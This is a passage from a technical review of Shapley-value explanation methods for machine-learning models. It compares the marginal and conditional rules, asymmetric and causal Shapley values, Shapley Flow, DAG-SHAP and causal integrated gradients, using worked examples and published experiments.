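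Others see this credit for unused inputs as useful. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model without body mass index to predict death within five years, using US health survey data from 25,535 people. The conditional rule still gave body mass index a score, because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference, and gave the other inputs less credit. They suggest that this could help to detect a model that reconstructs a removed sensitive attribute from other inputs, though they note that simpler checks, such as looking at correlations, can also detect such proxies.

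The second drawback of the conditional rule is that one must estimate a separate distribution for every set of fixed inputs, and the 28 inputs of the mortgage model have about 268 million sets. Sampling only some of the sets reduces this number, but each sampled set still needs its own estimate.

The obvious way to estimate a conditional average, looking up past cases that match the fixed values, fails when the inputs are continuous. If no other patient in the table shares any of this patient's exact values, fixing any single input leaves only the patient's own row, and v becomes f(x). The first input fixed then gets all the credit, and since each input comes first equally often, all inputs get the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. When they also tried accepting matches within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, the scores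 changed with the width.

Aas and colleagues replace the yes-or-no match with a weight. For each past case k, they measure its distance Dₖ from the case to explain, using only the fixed inputs, and compute

$$v(S) \approx \frac{\sum_k w_k\, f(x_S, x^{k}_{\bar S})}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_k^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Past cases that resemble the case being explained get more weight. The user must choose σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With a small σ, a few close cases dominate and the estimate is noisy. If σ is very large, all past cases count equally and the formula becomes the marginal rule. The choice of σ can therefore move the score of an input the model doesn't use anywhere between the scores given by the marginal and conditional rules.

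This method works well when only a few inputs are fixed. When more are fixed, hardly any past cases are close on all of them. Aas and colleagues then get better results by assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, for which the conditional averages have a formula. Their most accurate method on the skewed data used the weights for sets of up to three fixed inputs and the Gaussian formula for larger sets.

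Researchers are still working on how to estimate the conditional averages. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pre-trained models for tabular data, and notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown. It also describes the conditional rule as the standard in the field. That may be true of the definition, but Kernel SHAP as Lundberg and Lee published it computes the marginal rule.

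The third problem is that even with perfect estimates, the conditional rule can't distinguish causes from effects. Rozenfeld shows this by considering the two orders separately. If we fix X₁ first in the running example, X₁ gets 4 and X₂ gets 2, which makes sense if X₁ causes X₂. If we fix X₂ first, X₂ gets 6 and X₁ gets 0, which makes sense if X₂ causes X₁. The conditional score of (2, 4) averages the two, but at most one of these causal directions can be true in a graph without cycles, and with a hidden confounder neither is. Rozenfeld concludes that the rule treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it on correlated inputs.

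This criticism applies if one reads the scores as causal effects, but one can also read them as measures of information. Aas and colleagues observe that the conditional average is the best guess at f(x), in terms of squared error, for somebody who knows only the fixed inputs. The score of X₁ then measures how much learning its value improves that guess. Knowing an effect tells us about its cause, and vice versa, so a barometer deserves credit on this reading. The defence works, but anyone who adopts it cannot use the scores to decide what to change.

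### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the rules a catch-22. The conditional rule requires a model of how all the inputs are related, which may be harder to build than f, and the marginal rule depends on how f behaves in cases that don't exist. They take this as a reason to doubt that Shapley values are a good general measure of feature importance.

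Chen and colleagues reply that the right rule depends on the purpose. They recommend the marginal rule, which is "true to the model", for learning how a particular model works, and the conditional rule, which is "true to the data", for using the model only as a means of studying the world. Their example of the first purpose is a loan experiment in which following the marginal rankings lowered the predicted risk of default more than following the conditional ones.

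For the second, they used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 of the genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. However many top-ranked genes were counted, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did.

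This is better evidence than the contests over "true" Shapley values, because the simulation determines the 40 genes independently of either rule. However, the result comes from a specific property of the Lasso, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. The marginal rule gives the dropped genes no credit, while the conditional rule spreads credit across the group.

Chen and colleagues found that changing the model gives much the same benefit. An Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs, did about as well with the marginal rule. Fitting it took seconds, while the calculations for the conditional rule took six hours on a laptop. The experiment therefore supports spreading credit among correlated genes more than it supports the conditional rule itself.

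Another limitation of being "true to the data" is that the attributions reflect correlations, while a biologist choosing which gene to target needs to know causes. In the simulation, genes affected the drug response, but the response did not affect the genes. In a real patient, the disease changes the activity of many genes, and the conditional rule would credit those genes as readily as the ones that drive the disease.

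Chen and colleagues think that fidelity to the model is the better aim in most applications. They also suggest avoiding the dilemma by rewriting the model in terms of independent factors, so that the two rules agree and no draw is unrealistic. In the running example, if X₁ is the season and X₂ the temperature, the independent factors are the season and the unusual warmth for the time of year, which is 1 here. The model becomes f = x₁ + 2 · warmth, and both rules give 4 to the season and 2 to the warmth.

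But if X₂ is the cause, the factors are X₂ and the part of X₁ that X₂ doesn't explain, and X₂ gets all 6. For Gaussian inputs, both rewritings produce independent factors, so the user can't choose between them from the data alone and has to know which input causes the other.

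## Methods that use a partial causal order of the inputs

A user who knows that the season affects the temperature, and not the other way round, can answer some questions that the marginal and conditional rules leave open. Specifying such a partial order requires much less knowledge than specifying a causal graph of the inputs.

Two methods from 2020 use a partial causal order of the inputs. Asymmetric Shapley values use it to decide which inputs to fix first, and causal Shapley values use it to decide how to fill in the inputs that are not fixed.

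### Keeping only the orders in which causes come first

An ordinary Shapley value gives equal weight to all n! orders in which one can fix the inputs. Frye and colleagues let the user choose the weights:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{inputs up to and including } i) - v(\text{inputs before } i)\bigr]$$

Here π is an order and the weights w(π) add up to 1. To build in causal knowledge, the user gives zero weight to every order that puts a known effect before its cause, and equal weights to the rest. The value function v follows the conditional rule.

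In the running example (f = 2x₂, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3), if X₁ is the season and X₂ the temperature, only the order that starts with the season remains. The season gets 4, and the temperature gets the other 2 because it is unusually high.

The contributions within each order still add up to f(x) − f₀, so any set of weights preserves efficiency. The method also keeps linearity and the null player property, and gives up only symmetry. Game theorists had already studied such values as "random-order values" and "quasivalues".

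Frye and colleagues call the weights above distal, because they favour root causes. The same causal knowledge also permits proximate weights, which keep only the orders that put effects before causes. With proximate weights, the temperature gets all 6 and the season gets 0. A user who is certain that the season affects the temperature must therefore still decide whether the explanation should favour the root cause or the immediate one.

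These methods don't require a full causal graph because people very rarely know the causal model behind a dataset, which often has hundreds or thousands of inputs. Algorithms that infer the graph from data vary widely in how well they perform. A partial order lets users contribute whatever they know, from a single cause that belongs first to a complete order of the inputs, which leaves only one order to compute.

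### What asymmetric values show in practice

In the census experiment, where sex rose to the largest score, the neural network had 12 inputs. Frye and colleagues required four of them to come before the other eight. Only one in 495 of the possible orders meets this requirement (4! · 8! = 967,680 out of 479 million), and they gave each of those orders the same weight.

The scores in this experiment are averages over many people, and they measure how much each input adds to the model's accuracy. The network was right 85% of the time, but a model that ignored every input could be right 76% of the time by always predicting the larger income class. This leaves little accuracy for the inputs to add, so the roughly 3% that asymmetric values attribute to sex is a lot. Calculating these values required only a rough idea of what causes what.

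However, the method doesn't help with correlations inside the group of four, such as the one between race and native country. Asymmetric values divide the credit between these two inputs exactly as the conditional rule does, whatever the reason for the correlation.

A second experiment uses the reverse order to test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of university admissions with three recorded inputs: gender, department and test score. In both, more men than women get in (62% against 38% in one, 64% against 36% in the other). In the first set, this happens only because women apply more often to the more competitive department, which the researchers treat as fair. In the second, men at the university also recommend other men, but these referrals are not in the data.

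The method used only the three input orders, out of six, that place department before gender, so gender gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known. Gender's score was zero on the fair data and clearly above zero on the unfair data, while ordinary conditional scores would generally be non-zero on both. The marginal rule would probably also distinguish the two datasets, because a well-trained model of the fair data does not need gender once it has the department and the test score.

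The method seems most natural when the inputs arrive one after another. In a third experiment, a network classified one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps, according to whether the patient was having a seizure. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit over the whole second. Asymmetric Shapley values that respected the order of the time steps fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, which suggests that the rest of the recording adds very little. Frye and colleagues checked this by training separate classifiers on only the first t steps, for many values of t. Their accuracy closely followed the running total of the asymmetric scores.

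### Fixing inputs by do() in the real world

Heskes and colleagues argue that there is no need to drop any orders. They keep all n! with equal weight and change the value function instead:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Unlike in the argument of Janzing and colleagues, do() here applies to the real features and not to the typed-in numbers, so setting the season also changes the temperature. The result is the causal Shapley value. It has all four properties of a Shapley value, including symmetry, and like the other methods so far it explains the prediction f(x). (Do-Shapley values, despite the similar name, explain the outcome Y.)

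The orders and the rule can be chosen separately, so one can also combine do() with the restricted orders. The table gives the scores of X₁ and X₂ in the running example for all three methods. It follows the pattern in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by Bucur, a co-author of the method.

| Graph | Asymmetric, conditional rule | Causal, all orders | Asymmetric, with do() |
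|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (X₁ → X₂) | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | (4, 2) |
| Fork (X₂ → X₁) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Hidden confounder | (2, 4) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Mutual influence | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |

In the chain, the first two methods differ only in which orders they include. In both, fixing the season first raises the expected prediction to 4, and this order gives the season 4 and the temperature 2. Causal Shapley values also include the order in which the temperature is fixed first. That order gives the temperature 6 and the season 0, because the season can no longer affect the prediction once the temperature is fixed. Averaging the two orders gives the season 2 and the temperature 4, so the season gets half of its indirect effect.

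In the fork, both methods give X₁ an attribution of 0. Asymmetric values drop the order in which X₁ comes first. Causal values keep that order, but setting X₁ does not change its cause X₂, so v({1}) is 0 and X₁ gets nothing in either order.

When two inputs are related only through a hidden confounder, neither causes the other, so asymmetric values exclude no orderings and equal the ordinary conditional scores. In the example with obesity and sleep apnoea, obesity gets a score of 2 even though setting it would leave the predicted sleep unchanged. This error is the clearest case for using do().

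Under mutual influence, asymmetric values again drop no orderings, and under the equilibrium assumption do() gives the same result as observation. Symmetric and asymmetric values therefore agree, whether they use the conditional rule or do(). Asymmetric values with the conditional rule also give the same scores for mutual influence as for a confounder, and no partial order can distinguish the two cases.

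It may look odd that the causal scores for the chain, (2, 4), are the same as the conditional scores from the previous section. This happens because f ignores X₁. Take f = x₁ + 2x₂ instead, with the same values and variances, so that the prediction is 10:

| Rule (chain, all orders) | v({1}) | v({2}) | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 8 | 7.5 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Causal | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

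The conditional and causal rules give different values for v({2}). When the observed temperature is 3, the season's average is 1.5, and the conditional rule adds this to the expected prediction. Setting the temperature to 3 doesn't change the season, so the causal rule leaves the season at its usual average of 0. X₁ gets 6 under the causal rule, of which 4 is its direct effect and 2 is its half of the indirect effect.

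### Chain graphs

Computing v(S) with do() requires knowing how the open inputs respond when the others are set. A full causal model would provide this, but Heskes and colleagues consider it hardly realistic to require one. Even a complete graph may not be enough if it contains hidden confounders, because some effects of interventions are then not identifiable, meaning they cannot be computed from observational data and the graph alone. Heskes and colleagues instead use a causal chain graph, which has arrows between groups of inputs and undirected links within each group.

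The user builds the graph in three steps, and the computer does the fourth:

1. Put inputs of equal standing into the same group. In the bike-rental data, temperature, felt temperature, wind speed and humidity form one group, because nobody is sure how they affect one another.
2. Put the groups in causal order, so that inputs in earlier groups can affect inputs in later ones but not the reverse.
3. For each group with more than one input, say where the remaining correlation within the group comes from, after taking the earlier groups into account. The options are a hidden confounder and mutual influence.
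4. Go through the groups in order and draw values for the open inputs.

In the fourth step, the computer draws the open inputs based on the values in all earlier groups, whether fixed or drawn, but not on those in later groups. The draw also depends on fixed inputs in the same group if the user answered in step 3 that the group has mutual influence, but not if the user answered that it has a confounder, because setting one input then has no effect on the others.

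In symbols, let O be the open inputs of a group, F the fixed inputs of the same group and E the values of all inputs in earlier groups. Then the theorem behind the method is

$$P(\text{open} \mid do(\text{fixed})) = \prod_{\text{confounded groups}} P(O \mid E) \;\times \prod_{\text{mutual groups}} P(O \mid E, F)$$

The right-hand side contains no do(), so one can estimate every factor from an ordinary table of past cases, which makes the method practical. The proof uses the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for replacing interventions with observations. Setting an input in a later group has no effect on inputs in earlier groups, so it drops out of their factors. Setting an input in an earlier group changes the distribution of later inputs in the same way as observing it. Within a group, which of these two rules applies depends on what the user has declared about that group.

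Olsen, in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, gives an example of such a draw for the bike data. Two of the inputs, cosyear and sinyear, encode the time of year and form a group with a confounder. An earlier group contains only the number of days since January 2011. To compute v when only cosyear is fixed, the software:

1. draws the day number from its overall distribution;
2. draws sinyear given that day number, without looking at cosyear;
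3. draws the four weather inputs given the day number, cosyear and sinyear;
4. runs f on the result.

The pseudocode of Heskes and colleagues differs from the theorem in one detail. If a group has a confounder and several of its inputs are open, the pseudocode draws those inputs independently of one another. The theorem requires them to stay correlated, because they still share the confounder, which the intervention doesn't affect. The discrepancy can change the scores for a model with interactions, but not for a linear model, where only the averages matter.

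### The older rules as special cases

If the user puts all inputs into one group, the theorem reduces to the rules that need no causal graph. If the inputs in that group share a confounder, the method draws the remaining inputs independently of the fixed ones, which is the marginal rule. If the inputs influence each other, the method draws the remaining inputs conditional on all the fixed ones, which is the conditional rule. If the inputs within every group influence each other and the user keeps only the orders that put causes first, the result is the asymmetric values of Frye and colleagues.

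These results show which causal assumptions a user makes by reading marginal or conditional scores as effects in the world. The marginal rule is right if every correlation among the inputs comes from hidden common causes, while the conditional rule is right if all the inputs affect one another and have settled into equilibrium. Neither assumption is plausible for a dataset that contains both season and temperature, because season affects temperature but not the reverse.

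The third result also explains why the conditional rule is enough for asymmetric values. If every cause of an open input is either already fixed or not known to come earlier, and there are no confounders, then observing the fixed inputs gives the same average as setting them.

### Bike rentals in Washington

Heskes and colleagues tried their method on daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They trained XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many small decision trees, on 80% of the days and explained its predictions for the rest. The model has seven inputs, and they assumed this order:

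- the number of days since January 2011, which captures the growth of the scheme;
- cosyear and sinyear, with a confounder;
- temperature, felt temperature, wind speed and humidity, with mutual influence.

Marginal scores attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal scores gave the season much more of the credit for busy summers and quiet winters, and temperature less.

The difference is clearest for the October and December days with similar temperatures and predictions. Marginal scores give nearly the same explanation for both. Asymmetric scores put most of the weight on the season, while causal scores divide it between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation the most natural of the three.

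Their comparison leaves out the ordinary conditional scores. When Olsen reran the study and added them, they were "extremely similar" to the causal scores on these two days. In the running example, season and temperature form a chain, and a model that relies mainly on temperature gets the same scores from both rules, which may explain the similarity. The study therefore shows that accounting for the correlation between season and temperature matters, but it is poor evidence for do() in particular. A dataset with a strong hidden confounder would have been a better test.

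The study also shows that do() can bring back off-support inputs. Olsen's code calculates cosyear directly from the day number. When the software fixes cosyear at a December value and draws the day number from the whole two years, many draws combine a December cosine with a day in July. Nobody could carry out this intervention, since changing the season means changing the date. More generally, whenever the causal rule fixes an effect but not its cause, it draws the cause without regard to the effect's value. Asymmetric values avoid this problem for the causes the user has declared, because they never fix an effect before its cause.

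They are also faster to compute. If every order is allowed, the seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of fixed inputs. The assumed order leaves 20: the empty set, one set that adds the day number, three that add one or both season inputs, and fifteen that add some or all of the weather inputs. In another run, Olsen combined the two temperature inputs, computed every set and explained the predictions for 144 days. The conditional scores took 5 seconds, the causal scores 14, and the asymmetric causal scores 2.

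### A causal link of zero strength

The main objection to asymmetric values is that they can change a lot when the user adds a causal link that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with XOR, which equals 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose all four combinations of inputs are equally common and the prediction to explain is 1. The average prediction is ½, so the remaining ½ is divided between the two inputs.

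Neither input alone gives any information about the output, so whichever comes first gets 0 and the other gets ½. Averaging over both orders gives (¼, ¼) under the marginal, conditional and causal rules.

Suppose the user declares that X₁ comes before X₂ in the causal order, although X₁ has no effect on X₂. The data and the model stay the same. Asymmetric Shapley values then use only the order that starts with X₁, so the scores change to (0, ½). Causal Shapley values stay at (¼, ¼), because setting X₁ doesn't change X₂.

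A weak link has nearly the same effect. Heskes and colleagues let the two inputs agree with probability ½(1 + ε), where ε is the strength of the link from X₁ to X₂, and explain the case in which both inputs are 0:

| Method | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | −¼ | ε/2 − ¼ |
| Asymmetric | 0 | ε/2 − ½ |

As ε shrinks to zero, the causal scores approach (−¼, −¼), which are also the scores when there is no link. The asymmetric scores approach (0, −½). The same gap appeared with neural networks trained on simulated data.

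This matters because a partial order usually says only that one input may affect another, as with breakfast and the blood test. With causal Shapley values, the user does not have to decide whether it does, since the data determine the strength of the link. With asymmetric values, declaring the order can shift the credit even if the first input turns out not to affect the second. This happens only if the inputs interact in f. If f adds up independent inputs, each contributes the same amount in every order, so dropping some orders changes nothing.

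Asymmetric scores can reasonably be defended when the inputs are ordered in time. Someone who learns X₁ first learns nothing about the output, and learning X₂ then settles it. The scores (0, ½) describe this sequence correctly, just as the scores for the brain recordings describe how much each moment adds to what came before. Heskes and colleagues partly agree. They cite psychological research suggesting that people tend to give most of the credit to the root cause in a chain of events over time, and say that asymmetric scores may be preferable when there is a clear temporal order.

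For other cases, Heskes and colleagues prefer to average over all orders, which they compare to a theory that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios. It is unknown whether users find either kind of explanation more natural. Heskes and colleagues did not test this and recommend user studies to find out.

### What the user still has to assume

A partial order is much easier to supply than a full graph, but causal Shapley values need more than the order:

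- The order itself. Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong causal order would cancel the benefits of their method, and they want an expert in the subject to check it. The same goes for causal values.
- No hidden confounders between groups. A chain graph can place a confounder inside a group but not across two of them. If something unmeasured affects both an earlier and a later input, the method treats the whole correlation as an effect of the earlier one.
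- One explanation for each group. The user has to choose between a confounder and mutual influence, although real inputs may have both, and the data can't show which is right. In the running example, this choice alone moves the scores from (0, 6) to (2, 4).
- A distribution for the inputs. Heskes and colleagues assume a multivariate Gaussian, which is a poor description of an input such as cosyear, whose values are near their highest or lowest for much of the year.

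A user who is unsure about the causal order can compute the scores under several orders and compare them to see how much the explanation depends on the assumed order. Bucur mentions a study of COVID-19 in the United States in which the researchers considered three plausible partial graphs.

The R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) offers several alternatives to the Gaussian assumption. One converts each input to a Gaussian scale, draws samples there and converts them back. Another grows decision trees and draws from past cases in the same leaf. A third trains a neural network to fill in any combination of missing inputs. More flexible methods can be slower. In Olsen's test of asymmetric causal scores, the Gaussian method took 4 seconds and the neural network took more than 6 minutes.

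*shapr* also includes methods that train a regression to predict f(x) from the fixed inputs instead of drawing samples of the other inputs. These methods work for the conditional rule, with or without restricted orders, but not for causal values, because a regression on past cases estimates the average f(x) when one observes the fixed inputs, not when one sets them.

The error measure that the package reports can help users choose a distribution for the conditional rule, but not choose between the conditional, causal and marginal rules. It is the average squared difference between f(x) and the estimate of v(S), over many cases and sets S. In Olsen's run with Gaussian draws, it was about 1.10 million for the conditional rule, 1.15 million for the causal rule and 1.40 million for the marginal rule. This doesn't make the conditional rule the best of the three, because the conditional average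 minimises squared error, so even a perfect estimate of either of the other rules could not beat it.

### Explaining a whole model

Causal Shapley values explain one prediction at a time. Breuer, Sauter and colleagues (2024), in *CAGE*, use the same chain graphs to score how much each input contributes to a model's overall performance. They first compute the expected prediction under do(), then compare it with the true outcome:

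$$v(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\text{loss}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)],\; Y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

An input gets a high score if setting it to its actual value makes the model's predictions much more accurate, on average over the dataset.

Breuer and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a known causal structure. In one dataset, two inputs completely determined a third, which had the largest coefficient in the equation for the outcome. For a linear regression, this third input had the lowest importance score. They count this as a success and connect it to the principle that causally irrelevant inputs should get a score of zero.

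But the third input is relevant, since setting it from outside would change the outcome. The result also seems inconsistent with the method's own definition. Suppose X₂ is always half of X₁, X₁ affects X₂, and both the model and the outcome equal 2x₂. Fixing either input alone then removes all the error, so the two should get equal scores.

Both teams tested their methods on real data from a study of Alzheimer's disease, and the gains were small. The seven inputs were in three ordered groups: first age, sex, education and a genetic risk factor, then the protein amyloid beta, then two other biomarkers. Heskes and colleagues found that marginal and causal scores were quite similar because the inputs were only weakly related. The genetic risk factor was more prominent in the asymmetric scores. Breuer and colleagues saw only minor differences between their scores and scores from the version without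 causal knowledge, for both a neural network and a random forest. They also note that sorting inputs into groups gets harder as the number of inputs grows.

They suggest another possible reason for the small differences: complex models may learn only statistical correlations, so adding a causal order to the explanation doesn't mean that the model relies on it. The same caution applies to causal Shapley values. The indirect effect of the season on predicted bike rentals comes partly from the model and partly from the user's claim about the weather, which can't be confirmed by examining the model.

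## Methods that use the full causal graph of the inputs

A full causal graph of the inputs makes it possible to assign credit to individual arrows as well as to inputs. In the bike-rental example, this separates the user's claim that the season affects the temperature from how the model uses the temperature.

Methods that use the full causal graph require the user to decide, for every pair of inputs, whether one directly affects the other. Seven inputs have 21 pairs, and a hundred inputs have 4,950.

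### Scoring the arrows

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) uses the example of a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. Its four inputs are the season, whether it is raining, whether the sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet. The season affects the others, but the model directly uses only the sprinkler and the wetness.

Changing the season or turning off the sprinkler would change the prediction. However, the marginal rule gives the season no credit, while asymmetric Shapley values give it all the credit. Causal Shapley values divide the credit between the season and the inputs it affects. Wang and colleagues object that an input then loses credit merely because its effects are also in the graph.

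Their method, Shapley Flow, treats each arrow as a channel that carries the value of one variable to the next. At first, every channel carries values from a background case, such as a typical patient. The algorithm then switches the channels to the values of the case to explain:

1. Start at a source, meaning a variable with no causes on the graph.
2. Switch one of its outgoing arrows and recompute the variable at the other end.
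3. Pass the new value on in the same way until it reaches f.
4. Credit the change in f to every arrow along that path.
5. Go back and take the next arrow, until all of them carry the new values.
6. Repeat with the arrows in other orders and average the results.

The total to explain is the difference between the two predictions. Averaging over many background cases turns this into the familiar f(x) − f₀.

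In the chain of the running example (f = 2x₂, x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3), where the season X₁ affects the temperature X₂, the noise in X₂ is the unusual warmth of 1. With the noise as a separate source, the credits are:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| X₁ → X₂ | 4 |
| Noise → X₂ | 2 |
| X₂ → f | 6 |
| X₁ → f | 0 |

The averaging in step 6 matters when inputs interact. In the earlier example with f = x₁·x₂, the order of the changes determined whether the rise of 8 was all direct or all indirect. Shapley Flow averages the two orders and gives 4 to each path.

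### Credit that balances across every cut

Wang and colleagues define an explanation boundary as a cut through the graph that separates the variables taken as given, which must include all the sources, from the part treated as the model, which must include f. The boundary usually runs just before f. If it runs just after the sources instead, the part treated as the model also includes the mechanisms that connect the inputs.

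They use this idea to reinterpret the dispute between the marginal rule and its rivals as a difference in which model is being explained. The marginal rule is faithful to f alone, while asymmetric Shapley values are faithful to a larger model that combines f with the causal mechanisms among the inputs, provided the graph accounts for all the dependencies among them.

Shapley Flow covers all the boundaries at once. The credits on the arrows that cross any boundary add up to the same total. In the running example, the arrows into f carry 0 + 6 and the arrows out of the sources carry 4 + 2 + 0, both of which total 6. Credit also balances at each variable between the sources and f, so 4 + 2 flows into X₂ and 6 flows out.

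Wang and colleagues prove that theirs is the only method that meets four requirements. The credits must add up across every boundary, they must be linear in the model, an arrow that never changes the output must get zero credit, and an arrow that crosses two boundaries must get the same credit under both. Because of the last requirement, the algorithm follows each change all the way to f before it makes another. If we treat X₂ and f as one black box, a change reaches both at once.

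An input's score is the sum of the credits on its outgoing arrows. X₁ then gets 4 and X₂ gets 6, for a total of 10, although there were only 6 to explain. The total is too high because the 4 that passes through both inputs is counted twice. Scores from a single cut avoid this double counting.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict survival from 18 measurements of 9,932 people in a US nutrition survey. They compared a 40-year-old with a background case aged 35, with positive scores meaning a higher risk of death. Age scored 0.10 under the marginal rule and 0.16 under asymmetric Shapley values. Shapley Flow traced part of age's effect along the graph's arrows through blood pressure, which helps explain why the other two methods disagree.

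The conditional rule gave age an attribution of −0.26, as if being older protected this person. This happened because the person had low blood magnesium, which is typical of somebody older than 40. When the conditional rule fixes magnesium first, the expected age is higher than the person's real age, so then fixing the real age lowers the predicted risk.

Wang and colleagues' numerical test, which they reasonably call a sanity check, is less informative. With linear models, Shapley Flow had no error for either direct or indirect effects. On the nutrition data, the errors for direct and indirect effects were 0.0 and 0.8 for the marginal rule, 1.3 and 0.9 for the conditional rule, and 1.5 and 0.6 for asymmetric values. But these three methods give each input only one number, which can't match both effects when they differ. The test did not include causal Shapley values.

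### Intervening on one arrow at a time

Sun and colleagues designed DAG-SHAP to give inputs scores that add up to the usual total. The method is named after the directed acyclic graph, the technical term for a causal graph without cycles.

The method uses edge interventions, which fix the value passed along one arrow of the graph without intervening on the others. In the chain, one can make X₂ respond as if X₁ were 4 while f still receives an X₁ drawn from its usual distribution. An ordinary intervention, do(X₁ = 4), would set X₁ to 4 for both X₂ and f.

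The method applies the Shapley formula to arrows instead of inputs. If an arrow e ends at some variable, it must come before every arrow that leaves that variable. With Π as the set of orders that satisfy this condition, the scores are

$$\Psi(e) = \frac{1}{|\Pi|} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \bigl[v(\text{arrows up to and including } e) - v(\text{arrows before } e)\bigr]$$

$$\phi_i = \sum_{e \text{ leaving } i} \Psi(e)$$

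In the running example, the arrow from X₁ to X₂ raises the expected prediction from 0 to 4. Fixing the arrow from X₂ to f then raises it to 6. X₁ gets 4 and X₂ gets 2, so each input is credited with its own contribution and the scores sum to 6. Asymmetric Shapley values give the same scores using only a partial order, so knowing the full graph makes no difference for this model.

The choice between asymmetric Shapley values and DAG-SHAP matters when the inputs interact. Sun and colleagues object that asymmetric values never add a cause after its effect, so the cause receives no credit for their interaction. DAG-SHAP restricts only the position of the arrow from X₁ to X₂. The direct arrow from X₁ to f can still be added last, so X₁ can receive credit for its interaction with X₂.

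DAG-SHAP and Shapley Flow partly address the objection that declaring a causal link of zero strength can change the scores. In the XOR example, declaring such a link changed the asymmetric scores from (¼, ¼) to (0, ½). With the same link, DAG-SHAP has three valid orders of the arrows, and X₁'s direct arrow comes after X₂'s in only one of them, so the scores change less, to (⅙, ⅓). Shapley Flow's scores stay at (¼, ¼) if X₂ has a noise source.

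Sun and colleagues also criticise causal Shapley values, because fixing an effect gives it credit for influence that it inherited from its cause. In their example, X₂ equals X₁ plus its own noise, and both X₁ and the noise are uniform between 0 and 1. The model returns the larger of X₁ and X₂, and the case to explain is (1, 2). They report causal Shapley scores of ¾ for X₁ and 1¼ for X₂, and DAG-SHAP scores of 1½ and ½. They consider the DAG-SHAP scores right because X₁ also acts through X₂.

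Those figures start from a prediction of 0, but the average prediction is 1. Starting from the average, the causal scores are ¼ and ¾, and DAG-SHAP gives ½ to each input. An even split is reasonable, since X₁ and the noise are each ½ above their averages and X₂ is their sum. The example still supports DAG-SHAP, but not the claim that X₁ should get more credit than X₂.

They object that Shapley Flow's scores for the inputs don't add up and that only sources have a contribution of their own. The first criticism is correct, as the 4 and 6 above show. The second applies only without noise sources. Wang and colleagues gave every input a noise source in their experiments, and in the running example X₂'s noise source receives the 2 that belongs to X₂ itself.

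### How DAG-SHAP did in its tests

To measure accuracy, Sun and colleagues needed correct scores to compare with. They made a separate copy of an input for each of its outgoing arrows, computed asymmetric causal Shapley values on this larger graph, and added up the scores of the copies. The table shows the average errors when the model was a neural network:

| Method | Simulated data | Census income | Wages |
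|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Causal Shapley values | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP also had the smallest errors with XGBoost models. But each copy has only one outgoing arrow, so fixing a copy is the same as intervening on an arrow. The benchmark is therefore nearly the same calculation as DAG-SHAP, and the table mostly shows how much the other methods' results differ from DAG-SHAP's. People who prefer causal Shapley values on other grounds have no reason to switch because of these results.

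Sun and colleagues left Shapley Flow out of the comparison because every input in these datasets has its own contribution. Shapley Flow can represent such contributions with noise sources, so it would have been the most interesting method to include.

The method can handle a moderately large graph. On a graph with 100 inputs and 200 arrows, running it with 128 sampled orders took 57.5 seconds on 128 processor threads. Two such runs differed by about 5%.

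### Integrated gradients along a causal path

Sampling orders becomes too slow with thousands of inputs, as in studies of gene activity. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids this sampling by adapting integrated gradients, a method for neural networks and other models with a well-defined slope.

Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline, such as all zeros, to their actual values. At each small step it multiplies the model's slope in each input by the distance that input moved, and the sum of these products is the input's attribution:

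$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case being explained. The attributions add up to the difference between the two predictions. However, X₂ gets credit for its whole change, even if X₁ caused most of it.

The causal version keeps the straight line but asks where each movement came from. For each input that has causes on the graph, the user fits a surrogate, a small model that predicts the input from its direct causes. In the chain,

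$$x_2 = s_2(x_1) + h_2$$

where s₂ is the surrogate and h₂ is whatever it fails to predict. The chain rule from calculus then splits the credit for X₂'s movement:

$$\underbrace{\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{dh_2}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha}_{\text{direct credit of } X_2} \;+\; \underbrace{\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{\partial s_2}{\partial x_1}\,\frac{dx_1}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha}_{\text{indirect credit of } X_1}$$

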